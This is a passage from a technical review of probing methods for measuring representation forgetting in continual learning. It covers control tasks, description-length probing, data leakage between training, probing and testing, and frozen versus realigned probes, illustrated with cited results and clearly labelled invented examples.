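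The control also changed how ELMo's first two layers compared. A linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2%, against 96.6% on the second), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe guess the part of speech even if the representation contains no grammatical information. Two checkpoints of one network could differ in the same way. Fitting a control probe at every checkpoint with the same random labels would show whether memorising had become easier or harder.

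Control tasks are difficult to construct for images because images don't recur as words do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If every photograph gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new photographs better than chance, so selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus chance accuracy.

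A usable control must base its random labels on a property that test images share with training images. CIFAR-100, for example, groups its 100 classes into 20 broader categories. A researcher probing for the broad categories could assign each class to a random category, so that a probe would have to recognise the individual classes. But most forgetting studies probe for the classes themselves and have no finer label to randomise.

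*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solves a similar problem for data without word types. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on did better than their shuffled-label controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

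The shuffling version would also work well on photographs. If ships mostly appear on blue backgrounds, a researcher could group images by dominant colour and shuffle the class labels within each group. A probe that relies only on background colour would score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses Hewitt and Liang's original control, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random labels measures only the probe. A representation that clearly identifies each word makes the control task easier, so control accuracy also reflects the representation. In the 2022 paper, a probe that works by prompting the language model itself reached 74.48% on the control task. By that standard it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite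 conclusion.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. Its online code works as follows for n examples and K classes:

1. Send the first t₁ labels with no model at all, at log₂K bits each.
2. Fit a probe to those examples. The receiver can fit an identical probe, so the weights need no transmission.
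3. Send the next block of labels using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. Refit the probe to everything sent so far, and repeat until all n labels are through.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and θᵢ are the weights of the probe fitted to the first tᵢ examples, the total is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations),

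where i runs from 1 to S − 1. Voita and Titov begin with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount at each step.

The next table uses invented costs for 800 images from two classes. Sending the labels with no model would take 800 bits.

| Labels sent | Probe fitted to | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 images | 40 bits | 90 bits |
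| 201–400 | 200 images | 60 bits | 140 bits |
| 401–800 | 400 images | 100 bits | 120 bits |
| Total | | 300 bits | 450 bits |

By the last block the two checkpoints are nearly equal, and a probe fitted to all 800 images might score the same on both. Codelength summarizes the learning curve in one number, and it is longer for B because B's probe needed more examples to reach that level.

In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech test, probes reached 97.8% accuracy on a trained ELMo and 95.7% on one with randomised upper layers, but the codelengths, meaning the amount of data needed to send the labels, were 192 and 294 kilobits. Codelength ranked ELMo's first and second layers in the same order across random seeds, while accuracy did not. On the word-embedding layer, a standard probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's control labels than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), although the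 control labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173.

Applying the online code to a task sequence only requires refitting the probe several times per checkpoint, with the images in the same order each time. But an undertrained or overconfident probe assigns poor probabilities, which lengthens the code. A short code also doesn't show where the features came from, so code length needs the same comparison networks as accuracy does.

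### Untrained networks

A linear probe can score well even on layers with random weights, because these layers pass on much of their input in a recombined form and a linear classifier can pick out useful combinations. Ramasesh and colleagues found that probes on untrained image networks scored well above chance. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe on untrained layers identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, 0.9 points below a probe on ELMo's first layer and 0.3 points below one on its second.

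The language baselines are partly trained, because Hewitt and Liang, like Voita and Titov, kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. An image network with random weights starts from raw pixels, which makes it a weaker baseline. Hewitt and Liang report that Zhang and Bowman found a wider gap between trained and untrained language networks when the probes had less training data. An untrained baseline therefore needs the same probe and the same training images as the checkpoint.

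In a task sequence, an untrained network can serve as the baseline for task 1, but later tasks need an exclusion model, which is a stricter baseline.

### Should the probe be stronger?

Control tasks favour weak probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the reverse. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation R contains about a label T, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information I(T; R), and any probe q gives only a lower bound:

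I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss on held-out data, both in bits. A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so a weak probe underestimates the information present. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, which they consider a normal part of knowing a language.

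A probe's score gives only a lower bound on the information in a representation, so forgetting studies can't bound the loss of information by subtracting one checkpoint's score from another's. If the score falls from one checkpoint to the next, the representation may contain less information, or the probe may recover less of what is there.

Strong probes miss information too. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 multi-layer probes for each estimate and kept the one that performed best on validation data. For Turkish parts of speech, they still estimated 0.13 bits less information in the language model BERT than in fastText, a fixed list of word vectors. Under the paper's assumptions, BERT cannot contain less, because its vectors identify the words and therefore contain all the information in a fixed list. Apart from sampling error, the probe on BERT must have missed at least 0.13 bits, and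 they attribute such results to limited training data.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that a perfect probe finds as much information in BERT's vectors as in the original sentence, because no two sentences produce the same vectors. By the same reasoning, a perfect probe would never detect forgetting as long as the backbone gave every photograph a different representation, however mixed together the classes became. Pimentel and colleagues accept that researchers may care about how easily a label can be extracted, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease. Restricting the probe to linear boundaries defines ease only crudely, but it matches what a network's own linear head can use.

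Linear and nonlinear probes are most useful together. If the linear probe's score falls but a small nonlinear probe's does not, the classes have become harder to separate linearly but remain distinct, as in the example with opposite corners. If both scores fall, the damage is probably greater. A rise in the nonlinear score alone means little without a control, since Hewitt and Liang's larger probes fitted random tags almost as well as real ones.

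### Probes that stop too soon

An invented example shows how much accuracy a probe with a fixed training schedule can lose when a feature only shrinks. After task 1, unit A is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. Unit B is the same except that its sign is wrong for 20% of the animals. A probe that starts from zero weights and trains by gradient descent on the squared error relies on A from the first step and scores 100%.

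Further training shrinks A's values to +0.1 and −0.1 and leaves B unchanged. With a step size of 0.1, the probe now learns to use B almost at once, while its reliance on A grows slowly. For about the first 735 steps, B outweighs A whenever they disagree, and the probe scores 80%. After that it scores 100% again. A researcher who always stops at 500 steps would report 20 points of representation forgetting, although the classes are as separable as before.

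This fault may well affect published curves for plain fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuning left little variance along the directions useful for old tasks. They describe those directions as forgotten, but a direction with low variance can still separate classes if the probe trains long enough to use it. The fault would have less effect on methods that keep old features at their original size, so it would also exaggerate their advantage over plain fine-tuning.

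Researchers can refit some probes with ten times as many steps. If the scores rise, the original probes hadn't finished training. They can also rescale every feature to unit variance at each checkpoint, using only the probe's training images. This restores units that have shrunk individually, as in the example, but doesn't help when the weak direction is a mixture of many strong units. Whitening is a more complete fix in that case.

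The weights of an unpenalised probe don't always converge. If some boundary separates the training images perfectly, scaling up the weights always lowers the cross-entropy loss, so no finite weights minimise it. By Cover's count, such a boundary exists for every probe set of up to 513 images in general position. The probe then needs either a weight penalty or a stopping rule, and both depend on the scale of the features.

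### Fair comparisons between checkpoints

A penalty that suits the first checkpoint may be far too strong for a later one whose features have shrunk. Researchers therefore usually choose the penalty separately at each checkpoint, from the same list of candidates, using validation images excluded from the final score. Tuning the penalty for only one checkpoint would give that checkpoint's score an unfair advantage. For control probes, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reuses the penalty chosen for each corresponding real probe, so that the two have equal freedom to fit.

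Accuracy near 100% can hide differences between networks. If a probe scores 99% on a two-class task at both checkpoints, the network could still have lost much of the information that separated the classes, as long as enough remained for the probe to use. In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech results, accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between the trained and the random network, but codelength was about 50% longer for the random one. Harder tasks, smaller probe sets and codelength make such differences easier to see. Comparing error rates also helps, since a fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% doubles the error rate.

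Uncertainty is easiest to misjudge when tasks differ in difficulty. In the invented scores below, each run has its own random seed and selection of classes.

| Run | Right after the task | Later | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 82% | 2 |
| 2 | 78% | 75% | 3 |
| 3 | 90% | 88% | 2 |
| 4 | 81% | 79% | 2 |
| 5 | 87% | 84% | 3 |

The average loss is 2.4 points, with a standard error of 0.24 points if we subtract within each run before averaging. If we instead treat the two columns as separate samples, the standard error is about 3.1 points and the loss looks like noise. The runs vary mainly because some sets of classes are easier than others. That variation affects both columns, so subtracting within each run removes most of it. Error bars drawn around two separate curves can therefore overlap heavily even when every run shows a loss.

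The pairing should extend to the test images and the comparison networks. For instance, a full network and its exclusion model should start from the same random weights and use the same split of classes. Fitting five probes to one saved checkpoint measures only the variation between probe fits, which is small if the fits have converged. To measure how much forgetting varies between training runs, researchers have to train the whole sequence again from a new seed.

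## Data leakage between training, probing and testing

Leakage occurs when a probe's score reflects data that the researcher's claim excludes. It can make the score misleading even if the probe is well fitted and has a proper baseline. Leakage can affect one checkpoint more than another, so it can hide forgetting or make it look worse. The same data, such as the old task's labels, can be leakage under one claim and legitimate under another.

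### Old labels

A refitted probe is trained on the old task's labels. This invalidates a claim that the network can still give the correct answers without them, but it isn't leakage if the claim is only that the classes are still readable with labels. That claim already assumes the labels are available.

In the network whose two units changed places, the refitted probe classified every animal correctly because the network separated the two groups and the researcher's labels specified which one to call "cat". If the researcher had reversed all the labels, the probe would have learned just as easily to call every cat a dog.

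In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrain a classifier's last layer on a small labelled set so that it relies less on misleading cues such as backgrounds. They note that Rosenfeld and colleagues call a very similar step "cheating", because the networks they study must handle a new kind of data without any examples of it. Similarly, a claim about what the network itself has retained needs a test that uses no labels from the old task after that task ends, such as one using the network's original head or a frozen probe.

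### Near-duplicate images

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures from automated web searches. The same photograph can appear there several times with different colours or cropping, so one copy can end up in the training set and another in the test set. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for such pairs by using a small network's features to find the training image closest to each test image. One annotator then inspected the pairs from closest to farthest and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row.

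"Do We Train on Test Data?" reports 891 duplicates of training images among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, and 286 among those of CIFAR-10. The paper also gives slightly higher figures of 10% and 3.3%, which include duplicates within the test sets. A ResNet-110 misclassified only 2.9% of the CIFAR-100 test images that had a copy in the training set, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, of which 33 are duplicates for cockroaches and 29 for oranges, but none for bowls, buses or forests. The problem could therefore be serious in one ten-class task and negligible in another.

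A copy of a test image can raise a probe's score because the backbone trained on it, because the probe did, or both. Copies can make forgetting look smaller or larger than it is. For example, Davari and colleagues' probe accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task fell by 17.4 points. Suppose 8.9% of that task's test images had copies. If the probes classified all of these correctly at both checkpoints, accuracy on the other images would have fallen by about 19 points. If the copies helped only right after the task, and those images later became as hard as the rest, it would have fallen by about 16 points.

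Comparing the full network with an exclusion model removes part of this bias, because the probes on both models train on the copies. But only the full network's backbone was also trained on them, which could still inflate its lead over the exclusion model.

Barz and Denzler also created ciFAIR, which keeps the CIFAR training sets but replaces the duplicates in the test sets with new images. Across six network designs, the average error rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100, while the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Researchers can score existing probes on ciFAIR without retraining anything. However, Barz and Denzler did not look for duplicates within the training sets, so ciFAIR doesn't help a study that takes its probe's test images from those sets.

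Such a study needs its own search for duplicates, and the number found depends on how a duplicate is defined. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) used thresholds on pixel distance and visual similarity to remove from Tiny Images about 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 of CIFAR-100 test images. Under a looser definition that the paper discusses, there would have been nearly 14 million duplicates.

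### Pretraining on the probed classes

Many studies start with a network pretrained on ImageNet, which shares many classes with the later tasks. The probe may then use features from pretraining, so a high score late in the sequence doesn't show that the network retained what it learned from the task. Lanzillotta and colleagues' pretrained networks lost almost no probe accuracy, but two of their three datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, share classes with ImageNet.

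Overlap can also exaggerate forgetting. Hess and colleagues started with an ImageNet network that had already trained on the MiniImageNet classes, including those of the held-out task, so much of what the network later lost was learned in pretraining rather than from the tasks in the sequence.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much pretraining alone can contribute. Each image in their Waterbirds data shows a land bird or a water bird against a land or water background. The CelebA task is to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. They fitted a new last layer to held-out images and measured its accuracy on the group it classified worst, such as water birds on land.

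| Backbone | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained, then trained on the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, a backbone that never trained on the task came within about four points of one that did. On CelebA, the difference was 15 points. How much pretraining contributes therefore varies too much between datasets for a standard correction.

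A more thorough precaution is to remove the overlapping classes before pretraining. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) manually removed 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes that resembled classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, and pretrained a vision transformer on the other 611. *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (2022) describes the same procedure. With this pretraining, final output accuracy was still 66.9% for the method DER++ and 68.3% for PASS, compared with 46.9% and 32.4% without pretraining.

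These results show that pretraining helps even without the shared classes, but not how much the shared classes would add. Comparing the network with one pretrained on 611 randomly chosen classes could measure this while keeping the number of classes equal. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) reports that the list of removed classes isn't public, although its authors obtained it on request for their own leakage check. *Class Incremental Learning with Self-Supervised Pre-Training and Prototype Learning* (2023) reports a similar precaution for CIFAR-100 and a 100-class ImageNet benchmark.

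Some precautions against leakage prevent pretraining and later tasks from sharing images but still allow them to share classes. *Continual Learning in Deep Networks* (2021) rules out models pretrained on the same dataset as the later tasks, but a different dataset can contain the same classes. *Class-Incremental Learning with Strong Pre-trained Models* (2022) deliberately includes some classes in both stages and divides their images between the two. Separating the images would be enough to support a claim about remembering particular images, but not a claim that the network first learned a class during a later task.

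When the pretraining set is very large, copies of test images in it may matter less than classes it shares with the test set. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing test images with near-duplicates in the pretraining data barely changed its results.

A check that takes less compute is to probe the pretrained network before the sequence begins and to start the exclusion model from the same pretrained weights. A more detailed comparison could follow *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020), which fits linear probes to the classes a backbone was trained on and to five sets of classes it was not trained on, each about as large as the original set. Applying this design at several checkpoints would show whether probe accuracy falls differently for classes in the pretraining data.

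### Replay stores that contain probe images

The usual probe trains on all of the old task's training images, including any kept in a replay store. The network keeps training on the stored images, so their features may remain well fitted while those of other old images drift. If the probe's test images come from the official test set, the effect of this overlap on the probe's score could be small and could go in either direction. If they come from the original training set, the store may contain some of them, and the score will probably be too high.

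Kozal and colleagues provide indirect evidence by tracking a network's own accuracy on highly memorised training images from CIFAR-100. With 500 stored images, this accuracy started near 100% and dropped sharply within two tasks. With unlimited access to old data, it declined slowly and remained high. Networks can keep fitting old images they still train on, but no published study appears to have measured how much this fitting changes a probe's score.

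To check, researchers can record every image that was ever in the store, including those later discarded, and exclude them all from the probe's training and test images. They should exclude the same images when probing the earlier checkpoint, because some methods don't store a random selection. In one of Kozal and colleagues' experiments, for example, storing the images that the network had learned earliest gave a final accuracy of 25.9%, compared with 17.3% for storing those it had learned last. Excluding the images learned earliest would leave a harder set than the original.

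### Settings and checkpoints chosen with test data

Methods for reducing forgetting have settings such as the learning rate and the strength of a penalty. Researchers usually train on the whole sequence of tasks many times with different settings, then report the best result on that same sequence. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, point out that someone training on tasks as they arrive couldn't do this, because the later tasks wouldn't be available. They also list many studies in which researchers chose the settings directly on the test data.

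To measure the effect, they tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method on one set of classes, testing each combination with five class orders. They then applied the best combination unchanged to other classes. On the first 100 ImageNet classes, newer methods generally did better than older ones. On 100 other classes, the newer FOSTER and MEMO did worse than the older WA, BiC and PODNet, while DER did well on both sets. This suggests that part of the apparent progress came from tuning methods to the benchmark.

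Cha and Cho measured output accuracy, but the same selection can bias probe scores. If 30 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will look about 2 points better than the average. A researcher who picks the setting with the highest late probe score on the test images will therefore overestimate how much the network retained.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score can exaggerate forgetting. Kozal and colleagues use a common measure of forgetting that subtracts final accuracy from the highest accuracy at any checkpoint. If true accuracy is flat over ten checkpoints but each score has independent noise of 1 point, the highest score will exceed the last by about 1.5 points on average, and the measure will show forgetting where there was none. Representation forgetting avoids this because its first checkpoint is always the one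 at the end of the task.

*Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes one safeguard, which is to divide the stream of tasks into one part for tuning and another for final training and testing. Cha and Cho's method also lets researchers test settings on a less similar dataset. In one comparison, they tuned on 50 CIFAR-100 classes and evaluated on the other 50. A probe study could likewise use the first 50 classes to choose which layer to probe, how long to train the probe and which checkpoints to compare.

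### Reusing the task's own training images

Researchers usually fit a probe to the same images that the network trained on during the task. This can be a problem even though the official test images are separate, because right after the task the backbone has spent many passes fitting the probe's training images and has never trained on the test images.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how networks represent training and test images. They divided the average squared distance between an image's features and its class mean by the average squared distance between the class means and their centre. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio fell towards zero on training images but not on test images. Test images were also much more spread out than training images in the other combinations of network and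 dataset they tried. With smaller training sets, the features of training images clustered more tightly and those of test images less tightly. Tasks in a continual sequence often have only a few thousand images, so the difference between training and test features could be large.

A probe fitted to such tight clusters may put its boundary in the wrong place, as a network's head can when it trains on a small replay buffer. After several more tasks, the network may represent the old training images much as it represents images it has never seen. In Kozal and colleagues' run with a 500-image buffer, after the initial drop, accuracy on memorised training images declined at about the same rate as test accuracy.

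The later probe may therefore train on features that represent the test images better. In that case the early score is too low relative to the later one, and the comparison understates forgetting. The bias could also go the other way, because tight clusters are quick to fit, so an early probe might finish training within a fixed number of passes while a later one doesn't. In both cases, the two probes train under different conditions, and some of the difference between their scores may not reflect forgetting.

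The same problem affects comparisons with an exclusion model, whose probe always trains on images that are new to the backbone. If tight clusters lower a probe's score, the full network's lead right after training on the task is larger than it appears.

No published study appears to have measured this effect in continual training. In the closest work, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer either to the backbone's own training images or to held-out images, and did the same with two text datasets, MultiNLI (relations between sentences) and CivilComments (toxic comments). They balanced the data so that every group was equally common.

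| Dataset | Worst group, training data | Worst group, held-out data | Average, training data | Average, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.2% | 92.9% | 97.0% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 80.7% | 88.3% | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 71.5% | 74.7% | 82.5% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 58.0% | 70.1% | 92.0% | 87.2% |

Held-out data improved accuracy on the worst group in all four datasets, but average accuracy fell in three of them. Probe studies usually report averages, so these results don't show that reusing training images lowers an ordinary probe score. The amount of data also differed: on Waterbirds, the balanced training set had 224 images and the held-out set had about 500. But on MultiNLI, the held-out set was less than half the size of the balanced training set and still gave a better worst-group score, so the amount of data can't explain every difference.

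In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rarest groups out of the backbone's training and used them only to fit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose on three of the four datasets, including from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, although the backbone had trained on less data. The paper says that accuracy rose on all four, but the Waterbirds score it reports fell slightly. The results are consistent with the idea that images the backbone has already fitted are poor examples for training a probe.

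A three-way split of the old task's images would test the idea directly:

- The network trains on set A.
- Set B is the same size and has the same classes, but the network never trains on it.
- Set C is only for testing.

At each checkpoint, the researcher fits one probe to A and another to B, then scores both on C. The scores below are invented.

| Probe fitted to | Right after the task | Later | Loss |
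|---|---|---|---|
| A (used to train the network) | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| B (new to the network) | 84% | 67% | 17 points |

In this example, reusing the training images hides 3 points of forgetting. If the probe on B had scored 4 points higher at both checkpoints, reuse would have lowered both scores but left the measured forgetting unchanged.

On CIFAR-100, A and B could each have 250 training images per class, with the ciFAIR test images as C. The network would learn from half the usual data, so its losses would not be directly comparable with published ones. A second run with A and B swapped would show whether one set had easier images. Replay stores would draw only from A, to keep stored images out of the probe on B.

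## Frozen probes, linear realignment and individual features

When a network's old head stops working, the features it used have often only moved, and a linear map can recover much of the lost accuracy. Anthes and colleagues found that a misaligned head explains most of the accuracy lost on old tasks. Filus and colleagues extended the test from class labels to individual features and found none that had disappeared completely, but their rule for deciding that a feature has disappeared makes this result almost inevitable. In language models, some frozen probes work almost as well after fine-tuning, while others get noticeably worse.

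### Three scores at one checkpoint

Researchers can score an old task at a later checkpoint with a frozen probe, with the same probe after linear realignment, and with a refitted probe. Let h be an image's representation at the later checkpoint. The realignment map turns it into Wh + b, an estimate of the earlier representation. The frozen probe then applies its old weights V and bias c:

V(Wh + b) + c = (VW)h + (Vb + c).

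Applying the frozen probe after a linear realignment map gives another linear classifier on the new features h, so realignment can't beat the best possible linear probe on those features. It may still beat a probe refitted on too few labelled images, because fitting the map requires old images and their saved representations but no labels.

Realignment adds a test of the whole feature vector only if researchers check how closely the map reproduces every feature. Measuring accuracy after realignment isn't enough. Least squares predicts each old feature separately, and the best prediction of a weighted sum of features is the same weighted sum of their best predictions. The realigned probe therefore gives the best linear prediction of the frozen probe's old scores, which are only ten numbers per image when there are ten classes.

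The table gives invented values of one unit for the earlier example, in which fur texture overwrites ear shape.

| Animal | Unit after task 1 | Unit later | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, very pointed ears | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Cat, slightly pointed ears | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Dog, slightly floppy ears | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Dog, very floppy ears | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The accuracy of a frozen probe that predicts "cat" for positive values drops from 100% to 0%. Realignment multiplies the unit by −2 and restores the accuracy to 100%, and a refitted probe also reaches 100%. But realignment recovers only 80% of the unit's original variance. The other 20% came from differences in ear shape within each species, which this unit no longer encodes.

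A realigned probe can also score lower than a refitted one when the classes are still perfectly separable. Suppose there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a feature that was 1 for cats and −1 for dogs is now 0 for every dog, 1 for half the cats and 31 for the other half. A refitted probe with its boundary between 0 and 1 makes no mistakes. Realignment instead uses least squares to map the new values to the old ones. The cats at 31 make the slope of this map shallow, so the cats at 1 are mapped to about −0.3. The frozen probe, whose boundary is at 0, classifies them as dogs and scores 75%.

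The map, like a probe, needs to be tested on held-out images, because it can fit a small set of images perfectly regardless of how the network has changed. Kim and colleagues' representation discrepancy is a similar error, but it uses the largest error on any image instead of the average.

### How much of the loss comes from the head

Anthes and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, and repeated this five times with different random groups of classes. Averaged over the ten tasks, newly fitted heads recovered most of the accuracy that the original heads had lost.

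A Procrustes transformation is a stricter kind of realignment that can only rotate, shift and uniformly scale the representations. It closed about half the gap between the old heads and the new ones, so roughly half of the misalignment came from changes that preserved the arrangement of the images. The rest could include uneven stretching, which a general linear map would undo, and new features that only a refitted head can use.

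Anthes and colleagues also fitted heads for each task before the network trained on it, to check whether features from other tasks explained the refitted heads' good scores. Accuracy jumped when the task's training began and stayed above its earlier level for several more tasks. They conclude that the network kept something it had learned from the task itself. But they had no exclusion model, and Hess and colleagues' results with one suggest caution.

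Widening the last hidden layer reduced the misalignment, the part of it that deformed the arrangement, and the loss that remained with new heads. It did not change how well the network first learned each task.

### Movement that a frozen probe can't detect

A frozen probe can keep its score even if the representation changes a lot. In the two-unit network, the head subtracts the second number from the first, so it still computes 2 if further training moves every cat from (2, 0) to (5, 3).

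*Keep Moving* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2023) splits any change in a representation into two parts. One part lies in the readout range, the directions that the old head's weights span. The other lies in the null space, the directions at right angles to all of those weights, and doesn't affect the head's scores. A head for ten classes has a readout range of at most ten dimensions, so in a layer of 512 units the null space has at least 502.

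One study trained an image network with several methods against forgetting and compared them at similar levels of accuracy on the first task. Networks whose representations moved more in the frozen probe's null space, where changes don't affect the probe's output, learned the last task better. EWC and synaptic intelligence, a similar weight penalty, restricted this harmless movement as well as harmful movement. A stable frozen probe therefore doesn't show that a network kept its other features, since they could all have changed within the null space.

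### The first steps after a task change

Most studies probe a network only at the end of each task and so miss what happens in between. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, measured how far the features of stored old images moved in a single training step:

‖f_t(x) − f_{t+1}(x)‖,

where f_t(x) is the representation of image x after step t, scaled to length one. Their networks saw each new image once, replayed a few old ones, and had a single head for all classes.

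The features of old classes changed abruptly as soon as new classes arrived. Caccia and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the representations of new images and those of old classes. The network hasn't yet learned to recognise the new images, so their representations land near or between the clusters of old classes. The loss penalises this overlap, which suddenly produces large gradients on the old features and moves the old clusters away from the new images.

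The proposed remedy, ER-ACE, calculates the loss for incoming images over only the classes in their batch, while the loss for replayed images still includes every class. On CIFAR-10, final accuracy rose from 19.7% with ordinary replay to 35.6% with the smallest replay store, and from 38.7% to 52.2% with the largest. When the training images were randomly altered, ER-ACE's advantage with the smallest store fell from 16 points to 7, so part of the gain has another source.

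The distance the features move is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. In one version of the remedy, old features moved by an average of 0.025 per step during the second task, against 0.030 and 0.032 for the alternatives, with overlapping error bars, yet accuracy differed by more than 10 points. Projections of the representations suggest why. By the end of the second task, ordinary replay had clustered the images of each class again, but the head's weights were no longer aligned with the clusters. Caccia and colleagues didn't fit new probes, so their results don't show how much separability the network lost during the jump or how quickly it returned.

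### Following individual features

Filus and colleagues applied realignment to a ResNet-18 trained on three task sequences: CIFAR-10 in two tasks of five classes, 40 classes of tiny-ImageNet in two tasks, and all 200 tiny-ImageNet classes in ten tasks. They compared plain fine-tuning, LwF, EWC and DER++, which replays stored images together with the network's earlier outputs for them.

| CIFAR-10, output accuracy | Task 1, right after it | Task 1, after task 2 | Task 2 |
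|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 93.3% | 66.9% | 96.4% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% | 89.0% |

The network trained with EWC scored about 20 points below the others after the first task. EWC's penalty takes effect only from the second task, so it can't have caused this gap. The network's other training settings probably differed, which makes every later comparison with EWC hard to interpret.

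After each task, Filus and colleagues fitted a sparse autoencoder to the representations of that task's images. It has twice as many units as the layer has features, and about ten of them are active for a typical image. A unit counts as an active concept if its activation exceeds its own average on at least 5% of the task's images. They then passed the same task's test images through a later checkpoint and sorted the concepts:

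- A retained concept is still active at the later checkpoint.
- A seemingly deleted concept was active before and is now inactive.
- A recovered concept is a seemingly deleted one that becomes active again after realignment.
- A decodable concept stays inactive even then, but a linear classifier on the new features can predict which images used to activate it.
- A lost concept is neither recovered nor decodable.

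The deletion ratio is the share of originally active concepts that are no longer active. It was highest for plain fine-tuning and EWC and lower for DER++ and LwF, and it rose for every method over the ten-task sequence. Realignment reduced the ratio substantially for every task, and brought LwF's almost to zero on the two-task tiny-ImageNet sequence.

Frozen class probes showed a similar pattern. Over ten tasks, their accuracy under plain fine-tuning and EWC fell quickly to just above zero, below the 5% expected from guessing among 20 classes. Realignment restored most of the lost accuracy. Accuracy after realignment stayed nearly constant for LwF but slowly declined for the other three methods. This agrees with Hess and colleagues' exclusion test, in which LwF also retained more than plain fine-tuning.

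Filus and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall partly to lost information. But they didn't report the score of a refitted class probe, and without it the shortfall is only an upper limit on the loss of linear separability. A small nonlinear network recovered old features no better than the linear map did, which suggests that most of the recoverable change was linear, though they tried only one such network.

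### Why no concept counted as lost

None of the concepts met the definition of lost. Filus and colleagues call a concept decodable if the classifier that predicts its old activity has an F1 score above 0, where

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of images on which the classifier correctly predicts activity, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. F1 is above 0 if the classifier correctly identifies at least one active image.

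Suppose a unit used to be active on 50 of 1,000 test images, and the new features contain no trace of it. A classifier that guesses by coin toss would find about 25 of the 50 and raise about 475 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.09. Its chance of missing all 50 is less than one in a quadrillion. Filus and colleagues' classifiers weight active and inactive images equally overall, so without information about the unit they would guess "active" quite often. Finding no lost concepts is therefore not evidence that every concept survived.

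Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a very low F1 may mean very little is recoverable, and their scores are more useful than the rule. After plain fine-tuning, one concept had an F1 of 0.28 but a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on active and inactive images, so guessing gives 0.5. At 0.75, this concept was still partly readable. F1 is low for rare concepts even when the classifier is fairly good, because false alarms easily outnumber hits. Shuffling each unit's activity across images and refitting the classifier would give a proper baseline.

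Averaged over concepts, decodability was higher for LwF and EWC than for plain fine-tuning and DER++. DER++ had the best output accuracy on the ten-task sequence, so high accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that features are well preserved. But the averages cover only concepts that had become inactive, and these differ between methods. Without an exclusion model, some of the decodability may also come from later tasks.

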